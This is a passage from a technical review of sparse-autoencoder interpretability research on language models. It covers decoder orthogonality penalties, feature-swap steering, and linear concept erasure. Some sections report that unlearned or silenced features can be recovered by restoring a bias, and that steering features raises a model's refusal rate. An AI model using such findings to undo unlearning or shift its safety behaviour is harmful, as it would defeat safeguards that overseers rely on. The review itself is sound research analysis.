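Miller and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem about an idealized model. Suppose an activation is exactly $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $z$ lists the true strengths of the concepts present. The model estimates each concept's strength by projecting $x$ onto that concept's decoder direction, which gives $\hat{z} = Cz$. If all the directions were perpendicular, $C$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and every estimate would be correct. A matrix $A$ then turns strengths into scores for the possible outputs, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

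Now raise the strength of concept $j$ by $\delta$. Let $y_j$ be the output probabilities that would follow from the true strengths after this change, and $\hat{y}_j$ those that follow from the model's readings. Averaged over all the features one might change, the theorem gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\,\|y_j - \hat{y}_j\|^2 \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|(C-I)z\|^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\,\delta^2 (m-1)\,\mu$$

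Here $\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ can magnify a change in the strengths. The vector $(C-I)z$ is the error in the readings before the intervention, when features that are active together interfere with one another. The last term is the error that the intervention adds, since the squares of the spillovers $\delta C_{jk}$ onto the other features sum to $\delta^2(m-1)\mu$ on average. The factor of one half arises because a softmax moves probabilities at most half as far as the scores, which becomes a quarter after squaring, and splitting the error into two terms multiplies the bound by 2.

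With one more assumption the bound gets simpler. If a random set of $K$ features is active, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the right-hand side becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2 (m-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

The whole bound now scales with $\mu$, so reducing the average overlap tightens it. In a small simulation with random matrices, dictionaries with less overlap did give a smaller mismatch.

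But the bound is very loose for a dictionary of this size. At the Welch floor, $(m-1)\mu$ is 27.4, so the right-hand side can't fall below $13.7\,\|A\|^2(K\sigma^2+\delta^2)$. The squared distance between two probability distributions is never more than 2, so if $\|A\|$ is 1, the bound is informative only when $K\sigma^2+\delta^2$ is below about 0.15. The theorem gives a reason to prefer less overlap, but it doesn't guarantee that an intervention on Gemma will have small side effects.

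The idealized model also differs from the real one in important ways. It has a single matrix in place of the thirteen layers that follow the SAE in Gemma. A real SAE leaves some reconstruction error. Its active features normally have positive strengths, so contamination from several of them can add up, whereas in the theorem it can average out. The simpler bound also assumes that concepts occur independently, in which case overlap can only do harm. This excludes the helpful overlap that Prieto and colleagues found between "December" and "Christmas".

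The assumption about reading is perhaps the most doubtful, since an SAE detects features with a separate encoder. In the earlier example, the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6. An encoder vector of $(0, 1.25)$ for the second feature gives a score of exactly 1 on $d_2$ and 0 on $d_1$, so the first feature no longer causes a false reading in the second, even though the angle between the directions is the same. Costa and Tolooshams list this as one of several alternatives to perpendicular decoder directions. Others include adding a bias that cancels the expected contamination and changing the encoder's gain. They point out that a separate encoder can block false readings while the decoder keeps any overlap that helps reconstruction.

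An encoder can't do this for all 65,536 features, because the 2,304-dimension limit also applies to the products of encoder and decoder vectors. But it can put the unavoidable overlap on pairs of features that rarely occur together, and the TopK rule removes false readings too small to make the top 20. Miller and colleagues' encoder could learn such workarounds at every penalty, including zero.

### Swapping one name for another

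For the main experiment, Miller and colleagues found features for 12 male first names and prepared 30 word problems with a blank for the name. They tested swapping each name for each of the other 11, which made 132 swaps per problem and 3,960 tests in total. Wherever the feature for the original name activated, they switched it off and set the feature for the new name to 200, the strength that had worked best for all four models. Then they checked whether the answer was right and which name appeared in the worked solution.

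With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. An earlier version of the paper gave 70.9% and 60.1%, so the gap appears in both versions. All four models were good at suppressing the old name but had difficulty producing the new one.

The narrow error bars on these figures reflect only the resampling of test answers. The 3,960 answers come from 30 questions, 12 features and one SAE per penalty, and another training run might shift the results by more than the width of the error bars. Two questions in the printed list also have wrong answers. One is about four people sharing 8 gallons of root beer and lists the answer as 350, and the other involves a wait of 145 minutes and lists 27. If the scoring used those answers, it would lower accuracy for every model without favouring any.

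How often the new name appears is a measure of whether the swap took hold. A swap could score well on it and still disturb a good deal else. For unintended changes there are two other measures. ROUGE-L recall compares texts: it finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the reference text. Higher is better. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares patterns of activity in the SAE's features, and it is 0 when the two patterns are identical. The results for swaps of animals and of locations were:

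| Penalty $\lambda$ | Animals, text recall | Animals, feature divergence | Locations, text recall | Locations, feature divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

The strongest penalty clearly helped in two of the four columns, text recall for animals and feature divergence for locations. In the other two, the difference from no penalty is too small to tell whether it helped. For locations, both middle penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures. The confidence intervals overlap, so this may be noise, but if interference simply rose and fell with the average overlap, the middle penalties should have helped a little.

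### Animals, locations and a second model

The animal test used five animals and 16 questions, for 320 swaps. At strength 200, the model with the strongest penalty gave the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the model without the penalty. The new animal appeared in 93.4% of solutions with the strongest penalty and 90.6% without it.

At strength 10 the accuracy gap was wider, 78.4% with the penalty against 60.0% without it, but the swaps worked less well with the penalty. The new animal appeared in 48.7% of solutions with the penalty and 65.3% without it, while the old animal remained in 34.4% and 14.7%. Part of the extra accuracy may therefore come from questions where the model was still reasoning about the original animal. Comparing the models at a single strength can mislead, particularly if the strength a feature needs depends on how many other features lie close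 to it.

The location swaps don't support the main result. There were 140 of them, using five places such as a park and a library. At strength 200, the models with and without the penalty were equally accurate (91.4%), and the penalized model mentioned the new place slightly less often (56.4% against 60.0%, a difference of five answers). At strength 100, the penalized model was more accurate (95.7% against 90.7%) but again mentioned the new place a little less often. Miller and colleagues note that a solution often doesn't need to name the place, which explains why the rates are low but not why the penalty didn't raise them.

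They also repeated the procedure on Llama 3.2 1B, with an SAE of 14,336 features after layer 12 of 16. On 180 examples, the new name appeared more often at each higher penalty, and the two highest penalties also removed the old name more reliably. Unlike Gemma, this model still kept the old name in some examples at every setting. Its maths accuracy was somewhat lower at the higher penalties, but the error bars were too wide to establish a loss. The effect on names recurred in a different model with a smaller SAE placed later in the network, which is good evidence that it isn't specific to one dictionary.

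It is less certain that the angles cause the effect. With the strongest penalty, the Gemma SAE used about two thirds as many features as it did without the penalty, and the rest never activated. Suppose the unpenalized SAE spreads "Mike" over several features and the penalized one uses a single feature. Swapping one feature would then work better in the penalized SAE because that feature holds more of the concept, even if spillover onto other concepts were the same. Miller and colleagues think the unused features may be an inherent result of a strict penalty. If so, the improvement comes with a less detailed dictionary.

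The features that remained were about as easy to interpret at every penalty. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, described each feature in up to 20 words, based on the snippets that activated it most strongly. It then had to pick the snippet that best matched a given description. The test used only mathematical snippets. It also can't detect absorption, because a feature that doesn't activate on half the cases it should cover may still look clear in its strongest examples.

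### How far the claim of unchanged performance reaches

Miller and colleagues conclude that stricter orthogonality does not reduce performance. Their four models did not differ significantly in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the penalized ones did slightly better if anything. They place the results just below the 66.5% to 77.7% that earlier work reported for 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on the same data, which is respectable for a 2-billion-parameter model.

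But MetaMathQA includes rewritten versions of GSM8K's training problems, so both the SAE and the model had been trained on the kind of question used in the test. Even a damaging change to the dictionary might do little harm to performance on a task that the model had just been trained on for an epoch with that dictionary in place. Reconstruction error could have given an earlier warning, but the paper does not report how it changes with the penalty, even though it is part of the training loss.

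The swaps also test reasoning only weakly. In one problem, Mike writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 624 whatever the writer is called. In the paper's main example, the researchers replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums and fish, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still arrived at 624. This is a striking example of a model fitting a foreign concept into a sentence, but the calculation didn't depend on the concept, so the correct answer doesn't show that the model can reason with it. A harder test would swap "twice" for "three times" and check that the answer rises to 936 while the rest of the solution stays the same.

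Miller and colleagues tested no capability outside mathematics, such as general knowledge, code or ordinary conversation, and did not check whether the model still handles text unlike its training problems. The model with $\lambda = 0$ was also tuned on maths and also runs through an SAE, so comparing against it shows how much the penalty reduces performance on that one task, but not how much the whole procedure does.

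### The cost of sending everything through an SAE

Chen and colleagues measured part of that downside. They also used LoRA to adapt a model to a frozen SAE, but they trained it to minimise the divergence between its next-token predictions with the SAE in place and those of the original model. This training favoured restoring the model's original behaviour. Miller and colleagues instead used ordinary next-token prediction on maths problems, which does not penalise changes to the model's other behaviour.

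For SAEs on Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss that the SAE had caused. Adapting only the layer just after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting every later layer. Although the average loss fell, it rose on 37% of tokens.

Accuracy on the MMLU exam gives a more concrete idea of what remains lost:

| Model | Original | With SAE | With SAE, adapted | Adapted, SAE removed |
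|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The exam has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Inserting the SAE therefore removed about a fifth of the smallest model's advantage over guessing, and adaptation restored less than a third of that loss. The same model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, also fell, from 55.0% to 50.9% with the SAE, then rose to 52.1% after adaptation.

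The loss in Miller and colleagues' models is probably larger. Their SAE keeps 20 features per token, whereas the Gemma SAEs that Chen and colleagues trained themselves kept 64, and sparser SAEs generally cause a larger loss. Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned only on maths. It is unknown how much the angle penalty adds to the loss. MMLU scores for the four models, and for a Gemma fine-tuned on MetaMathQA without an SAE, would separate the effects of the maths tuning, the SAE and the penalty.

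Adapting the model can improve steering even when the dictionary doesn't change. Chen and colleagues steered with four features, including one for Donald Trump and one for San Francisco, and compared the adapted model with the original. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering raised the likelihood of matching text by 0.4 to 2.5 points more in the adapted model, with no significant increase for unrelated text. Feature quality barely changed, with an absorption score of 0.205 before adaptation and 0.210 after. Miller and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because their unpenalized model was adapted too. But anyone who compares a penalized and adapted model with the original would attribute some of the adaptation's effect to the angles.

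Separating features at several depths would require inserting more than one SAE into the model, and its predictions get worse quickly as SAEs are added. With three SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45. With seven, it lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78, so the adapted model still predicted text worse than the one with three.

Chen and colleagues' adapted models can run without the SAE when it isn't needed, and the 2B model then scores as well on MMLU as it did originally. Removing the SAE from Miller and colleagues' model would defeat the purpose, because the nearly perpendicular directions belong to the SAE's decoder and the model uses them only while the SAE is in place. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction therefore hurts the model's performance on every token.

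## Separating two overlapping features in a small autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Miller and colleagues had to judge side effects from the text that Gemma wrote. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network small enough to trace every feature exactly. They set the angle between two features, A and B, then tried to remove B and measured the damage to A. When the two features pointed in opposite directions, removing B's direction ruined A as well. Training the network to stop outputting B left A unharmed, but the network still held B, and changing a single number brought much of it back.

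The network compresses 16 numbers into four and then rebuilds the 16. Each input number is one feature. It is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The network computes

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

Column $e_i$ of the encoder $E$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the hidden state $h$. Row $u_i$ of $U$ and the bias $b_i$ produce that feature's output. Samanta and colleagues gave $e_A$ and $e_B$ a length of 0.2, chose the cosine $\rho$ between them, and filled the other 14 columns at random. They then froze $E$ and trained the other parameters.

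The design comes from Elhage and colleagues' toy models. This autoencoder packs features together, whereas an SAE is meant to separate them. The experiment involves no SAE, but the columns of $E$ are the true feature directions that an SAE's decoder would have to recover.

### The price of keeping A

A linear edit multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $P$. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of A and B, scaled to length 1. The simplest edit subtracts the state's component along $v$. This removes B completely but shortens A to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its original length.

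A better matrix would keep A whole, so that $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$. To see what that takes, split A's direction into a part along B and a remainder:

$$u = \rho\, v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

where $s$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $v$. Applying $P$ to both sides wipes out the first part and leaves $u = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Ps$, so

$$Ps = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

Both $s$ and $u$ have length 1, so $P$ must stretch $s$ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The matrix removes the part of A that overlaps with B and rebuilds A from the rest, so the stretch factor grows as the overlap increases.

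| Cosine between A and B | Length of A after simple removal | Least amplification that keeps A whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |
| 1 or −1 | 0 | impossible |

When the two directions are opposite, $v = -u$, so $Pv = -Pu$. Any matrix $P$ that sends B to zero also sends A to zero.

Amplification matters because the hidden state contains more than A and B. For the earlier directions $(1, 0)$ for A and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for B, which have a cosine of 0.6, the matrix with rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 0)$ keeps A and removes B. But it also turns a third feature at $(0.8, -0.6)$ into $(1.25, 0)$, which is 25% longer and points in the same direction as A. Limiting the amplification can distort A instead. At a cosine of 0.99 and a limit of 2, removing B completely leaves A with an error of at least 72% of its length.

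For a typical pair of SAE features, the amplification is small. The average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.354 that Korznikov and colleagues measured in an ordinary Gemma SAE implies an amplification of only 1.07. But this bound is for an edit that has to preserve just one other feature. If the features to be kept span the whole space, a matrix that leaves each of them unchanged also leaves B unchanged, so any linear edit that removes B must alter at least one of them. Fifteen random directions in four dimensions span the space, and so would almost any large SAE dictionary.

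### Whether opposite pairs occur

Trained SAEs also contain features with nearly opposite directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that features which activate on a large share of tokens tend to come in such pairs. The two features are often halves of one variable. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that feature activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both ends of a scale such as sentiment. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that, with a weak sparsity penalty, a variable gets a pair if it is active more than half the time. Deleting the axis shared by such a pair removes one variable, which may be what the editor wanted. But in Samanta and colleagues' network, A and B are unrelated, so deleting their shared axis does damage by removing A.

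Unrelated features can also become opposites without anyone making them so. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train from the start, A and B ended up with a cosine below −0.9 in 13 of 240 runs, and in 116 of 240 when the data never contained A and B together. An SAE may not reveal this. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an SAE trained on a toy network with opposite pairs learned one direction for each pair and activated for only one of the pair's two members. Someone relying on that SAE would have no warning that deleting the direction also deletes the other member.

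### LEACE and the damage to A

Removing a direction requires knowing it, but least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs only examples labelled for whether a concept is present. It aims to stop any linear classifier from predicting the concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess would. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, who introduced the method in *LEACE* (2023), proved that this holds exactly when the average edited activation is the same with and without the concept.

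Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is

$$r(h) = h - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

where $c$ is the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. The edit moves each activation only along $c$. The covariance determines how far, taking account of how the activations vary and correlate. If they are centred on zero, uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction, LEACE reduces to simple removal of one direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

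The guarantee concerns a classifier's average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples with the concept above those without it. AUROC measures this ranking as the probability that a random input containing B scores higher than a random input without B, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Samanta and colleagues compared three ways of getting rid of B in 30 networks where A and B were opposite:

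| Intervention | AUROC for B | Squared error on A | Mean squared error on the 15 other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Train B's output to stay low | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Both edits to the hidden state more than doubled the error on A. After the edits, the network did no better on A than one that always output zero for A, which would have an expected error of about 0.041. LEACE still met its guarantee, which covers only B.

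Removing B's direction added more error to A than to any other feature, but A accounts for only about a third of the added error. The rest was in the other 14 features. Samanta and colleagues hadn't placed any of them near B, but random directions in four dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.5. They report these errors only for opposite directions, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the error shrinks as the angle changes.

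### Linked concepts in language models

The same trade-off appears when researchers edit language model activations using concepts identified from labels instead of an SAE. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies while trying to preserve information about whether the person was a professor. In their hardest setting, 90% of the biographies described male professors or female non-professors. Removing gender with LEACE left only 7% of the squared covariance between the activations and the professor label.

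Their own method, SPLICE, also requires this covariance to stay unchanged. It works only if the two concepts' directions don't coincide after the activations are rescaled to equal variance. For two yes-or-no concepts, this condition is again $|\rho| < 1$.

An edit meant to preserve the second concept may amplify it. In Llama 2 7B, Holsteg and colleagues removed the gender stereotypes attached to professions ("plumber" suggests a man) and tried to keep factual gender ("waitress" means a woman). Before the edit, each extra point of factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. LEACE lowered that factor to 12.1, while SPLICE raised it to 24.3, or to 78.2 when applied to the last nine layers. In Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4, so amplification isn't inevitable.

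They also proved that the choice between LEACE and SPLICE makes no difference if someone retrains the final linear layer afterwards without regularization, because the new layer can rescale whatever signal is left. The distortion causes harm when the layers that take the edited activations as input stay frozen, as they normally do when someone steers a language model.

Erasing a concept that a model uses everywhere raises the loss far more. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method that ignores the correlations among activations raised it to 3.24. So the increase under LEACE mostly reflects the model's reliance on part of speech, and much of the further increase under the cruder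 method comes from damage to other information.

### A silent output with the feature still behind it

The last row of the toy network's results looks like a free lunch, since B disappears and A is unharmed. Samanta and colleagues got it by leaving the hidden state alone and adding a penalty on B's output. With $t$ as B's true strength and $y$ as the output, the part of the loss that involves B is

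$$\frac{(y-t)^2}{16} + y^2$$

which is smallest at $y = t/17$. Under this loss, then, an ideal solution is the best available output for B at a seventeenth of its strength. Shrinking an output this way leaves its ranking of inputs intact, with an AUROC of 0.853 in these networks. Anyone who checked only the size of the output would wrongly conclude that the network had lost B.

In practice, training went further and drove B's output to zero on nearly every input. This didn't affect A's output, because each output has its own weights and the encoder was frozen. A language model doesn't have a separate output for each concept.

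To find out whether B was still there, Samanta and colleagues looked at the score before the ReLU. If B is present alone at strength $m$, the score is

$$z_B = (u_B \cdot e_B)\,m + b_B$$

Suppose the product $u_B \cdot e_B$ is 1 and the bias is −0.1. When B has strength 0.5, the output is 0.4. If training lowers the bias to −1.2, the output is zero at every possible strength, but the score still rises with B's strength. The product remained positive in all 100 opposite-direction networks in the largest experiment.

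They then restored B's old bias and changed nothing else. The AUROC for B rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the network detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. In the separate group of 30 networks, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.820, close to the 0.853 measured before suppression. The recovery is partial and requires a saved copy of the old bias, so it is more useful as a test of what the network still holds than as a practical attack.

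A larger output alone is weak evidence that the two features have been separated. A control that replaced the negative score with its absolute value also raised the output. But when A points the opposite way from B, it pushes the score further below zero, so taking the absolute value made inputs with A alone look like strong cases of B. The AUROC fell to 0.159, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Tests that use only inputs containing B would have missed this failure.

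No output can remove all of the loss in the opposite-direction networks. The pair contributes $e_B(x_B - x_A)$ to the hidden state, so A at strength 0.3 makes the same contribution as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3.

The angle between A and B had almost no effect on the recovery. Across 15 cosines from 0 to −1, the average AUROC with the old bias restored stayed between 0.810 and 0.817. Separating two features makes it easier to remove one from the hidden state, but in this network it doesn't make a silenced feature harder to bring back.

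### When the encoder can change

With the encoder frozen, training could not remove information about B from the hidden state. Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression while training the encoder at the same rate as the rest of the network. The average length of $e_B$ fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, about 1% of its original value. Restoring the old bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501. The score of a linear probe, trained separately to detect B from the hidden state, fell from 0.867 to 0.511. B faded similarly when it started perpendicular to A, so the overlap between the two features was not the cause.

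The obvious suspect is the penalty on B's output, but a further experiment points elsewhere. The researchers took the 30 networks with B already silenced, unfroze the encoder, and trained copies of each in different ways for 5,000 steps:

| What the copy trained on | Length of $e_B$ | Linear probe for B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
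| The 15 other outputs, with B set to zero in the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| B's own output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training on only the other outputs shrank B almost to zero, even though that loss had no term for B's output. B barely shrank when the training loss covered its own output, with the penalty included.

B is independent of the other features, so its contribution to the hidden state can't help predict them. It can only add noise to their outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues show that the loss on the other outputs is

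$$L(e_B) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{16}\; e_B^\top H\, e_B$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in the hidden state. The second term is never negative, and training can reduce it by shrinking $e_B$ in every direction that the other outputs use. Normally B's own reconstruction loss resists this. In networks that kept training with an unfrozen encoder but no penalty on B, the average length of $e_B$ rose to 0.34. Once the network has stopped reporting B, nothing rewards it for keeping the space that B takes up.

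The formula assumes that B is independent of the features the network keeps. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between related features can help reconstruction, so training on such features could preserve part of B.

A feature can become harder to read when only its neighbours change. In the copies where B was set to zero in the inputs, $e_B$ did not change, but the linear probe's score for B fell from 0.867 to 0.702 because the other features' directions had changed.

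Even where $e_B$ had shrunk to about 1% of its original length, gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible kind of probe, still detected B with an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.931 before suppression. The remaining signal was very faint. Random noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's original typical size reduced the trees to chance, whereas before suppression they scored 0.915 with the same noise. LEACE has a similar limitation because its guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information.

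### How much carries over to a language model

The amplification bound is a theorem about directions, so it applies to SAE decoder directions as much as to the columns of $E$. It limits what a matrix can do to the features' contributions, however, and says nothing about how a model's later layers will respond. The recovery scores depend heavily on the network:

- When the encoder learned its own directions before suppression, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658.
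- With a second trainable layer between the encoder and the output, the restored bias gave just 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.
- With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007 but left the AUROC at 0.851, so there was no ranking to recover.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a tiny transformer with a 32-token vocabulary. Raising the bias for one token increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035, but raising a token's bias always makes that token more likely, so this result is not evidence about a hidden feature. They don't claim that unlearning works the same way in language models as in their network, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that, for their own toy models, it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

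The closest test in a full-sized network uses SAE features, though in an image classifier. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to a vision transformer, each meant to make it forget one class of image, such as birds. They then used an SAE to find the features for that class, and pushed those features' activations in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model. This restored accuracy on the forgotten class for most methods. Accuracy rose from 0% to over 95% in a model retrained without any bird images, but stayed at 0% with a method that resets whole layers.

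This is weaker evidence of hidden features than it seems. The restored activations came from the original model, which still recognized birds, and Jang and colleagues multiplied the difference between the two models by ten. The test therefore shows that the unlearned model's later layers still respond to bird features, but not that the model still produces those features itself. Putting back a bias, by contrast, adds no information about the input, so a closer comparison would be a probe trained on the unlearned model's own activations.

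The fading of B is even harder to extrapolate to language models. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that an update aimed at one entity in a language model also shifts others whose representations overlap with it. But a language model's features are correlated, and many later computations use each of them, which could protect a feature that nobody is training on. The toy network gives no estimate of how far features drift when someone fine-tunes a language model, so the drift has to be measured in the language model itself.

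## Whether decoder angles predict what an intervention does

Widening the angles between features is worth the drawbacks only if those angles affect what happens when someone changes a feature in a language model. Three studies from 2026, all using SAEs trained on language models, compared the angles that training had produced with the steering a feature needs, with the feature's effects on the model's output, or with the way features interfere when they are active together. None of the studies tried to edit the angles.

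### Crowded features need less steering

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether a dictionary alone can show how hard someone will have to push a feature. They steered by adding $\alpha\, d_f$ to the model's activation and recorded the minimum steering strength, the smallest $\alpha$ that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points:

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \geq 0.10\}$$

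Here $B$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses to answer. They tried eight strengths between 0.25 and 20. They tested features that activated more often on such prompts than on neutral text and had at least some effect on the model's output.

Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 directions nearest to it. This averaged 0.212 in the Gemma 2 9B dictionary at layer 20, so each unit of steering along a typical feature also raised the readings on its 50 neighbours by about 0.2. If those neighbours also promote refusal, they add to the effect, so a feature with close neighbours should need less steering than an isolated one.

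Khan and colleagues measured this with rank correlations, which are −1 if the most crowded features always need the least steering and 0 if there is no relation:

| Model and layer | Features in SAE | Neighbour density | Largest single cosine | Neighbour density, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.288 | −0.299 | −0.206 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | −0.435 | −0.404 | −0.394 |
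| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | −0.512 | −0.425 | −0.222 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 16,384 | −0.125 | −0.150 | −0.149 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.546 | −0.490 | −0.523 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | −0.327 | −0.409 | −0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | −0.188 | −0.266 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | −0.220 | −0.163 | −0.220 |

The last column includes the features that never reached the threshold, and the two columns before it exclude them. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma, including the 27 features that failed even at strength 20 weakens the correlation from −0.512 to −0.222. If isolation makes features hard to steer, those 27 should be the most isolated of all, and including them should leave the correlation about as strong. It didn't, so they can't have been unusually isolated. In a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, the features that failed were if anything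 the crowded ones, and density had no relation to steering strength among the rest.

The correlation at layer 24, the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B, is too weak to distinguish from zero. This may be due more to the test than to the layer. The activation scale there was about 2.5 times that at layer 22, so the same nominal strengths produced interventions about 2.5 times as large, and the model's text often became incoherent.

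Even the good correlations predict how features rank by required strength, not how much strength each one needs. A straight-line relation with a correlation of −0.546 would explain about 30% of the variance. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict the required strength of features held out from the fit, they explained at most 7% of the variance in any of the five Gemma tests, and 2.5% in the test with the best correlation. They attribute this to the coarse set of strengths. For one SAE, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5, which leaves little variance to explain. That is plausible, but nobody could choose a usable steering strength from the dictionary this way.

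Refusals were counted with a keyword search for phrases such as "I cannot", which found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified, although nearly everything it flagged was a refusal. Khan and colleagues reason that these misses weaken the measured correlation and that the true one is probably stronger. That follows only if the misses are unrelated to crowding. If steering along a crowded feature makes the model use stock phrases more often, the keyword search itself would create part of the correlation.

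They also looked for direct evidence that neighbours help. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with a "refusal direction", compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But they computed that direction by averaging the decoder directions of the features under test. A tight cluster of tested features shifts the average towards the cluster, so the neighbours of those features will tend to have a high cosine with it even if they are unrelated to refusal. A refusal direction computed from the model's activations would have been a better check.

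### What wider angles could do to steering

If crowded features are easy to steer because their neighbours contribute to the effect, then spreading features apart could raise the strength needed to steer them. This is an inference, since Khan and colleagues compared features within a dictionary and did not widen any angles. Miller and colleagues' experiments give it mild support. Their model with the strongest overlap penalty swapped names more reliably than the unpenalized model at strength 200, but its animal swaps worked less often at strength 10.

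*Look Before You Steer* also contains contrary evidence. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the tested features had an average neighbour density of 0.194 in the smaller dictionary and 0.323 in the larger, but those that reached the threshold needed the same average strength in both, 3.39. A feature's crowding may matter only relative to the rest of its dictionary, in which case widening every angle at once would change little. However, the two dictionaries contain different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density.

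The spillover onto another feature is the steering strength times the cosine between the two features' decoder directions. Suppose a penalty halves a cosine from 0.2 to 0.1, but the editor must now steer at 6 instead of 3. The spillover is still 0.6, and the activation moves twice as far. Large pushes can also break the output. Across the strengths tested at layer 20, about a quarter of the outputs were too broken to score.

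Khan and colleagues did not test whether steering changed anything besides refusal. They suspect that crowded features also disturb more of the model's other behaviour because they are easy to move, but they leave this for later work. This is the result that someone deciding whether to edit the angles would most want. If crowded features do cause more side effects, even when each feature is steered at the minimum strength it needs, separating them could be worth some extra steering. Separating them would gain nothing if isolated features cause as many side effects because they need stronger steering.

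### One feature, different effects

A decoder direction is the same for every text, but later layers respond to it differently depending on the rest of the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters with their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features and placed after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

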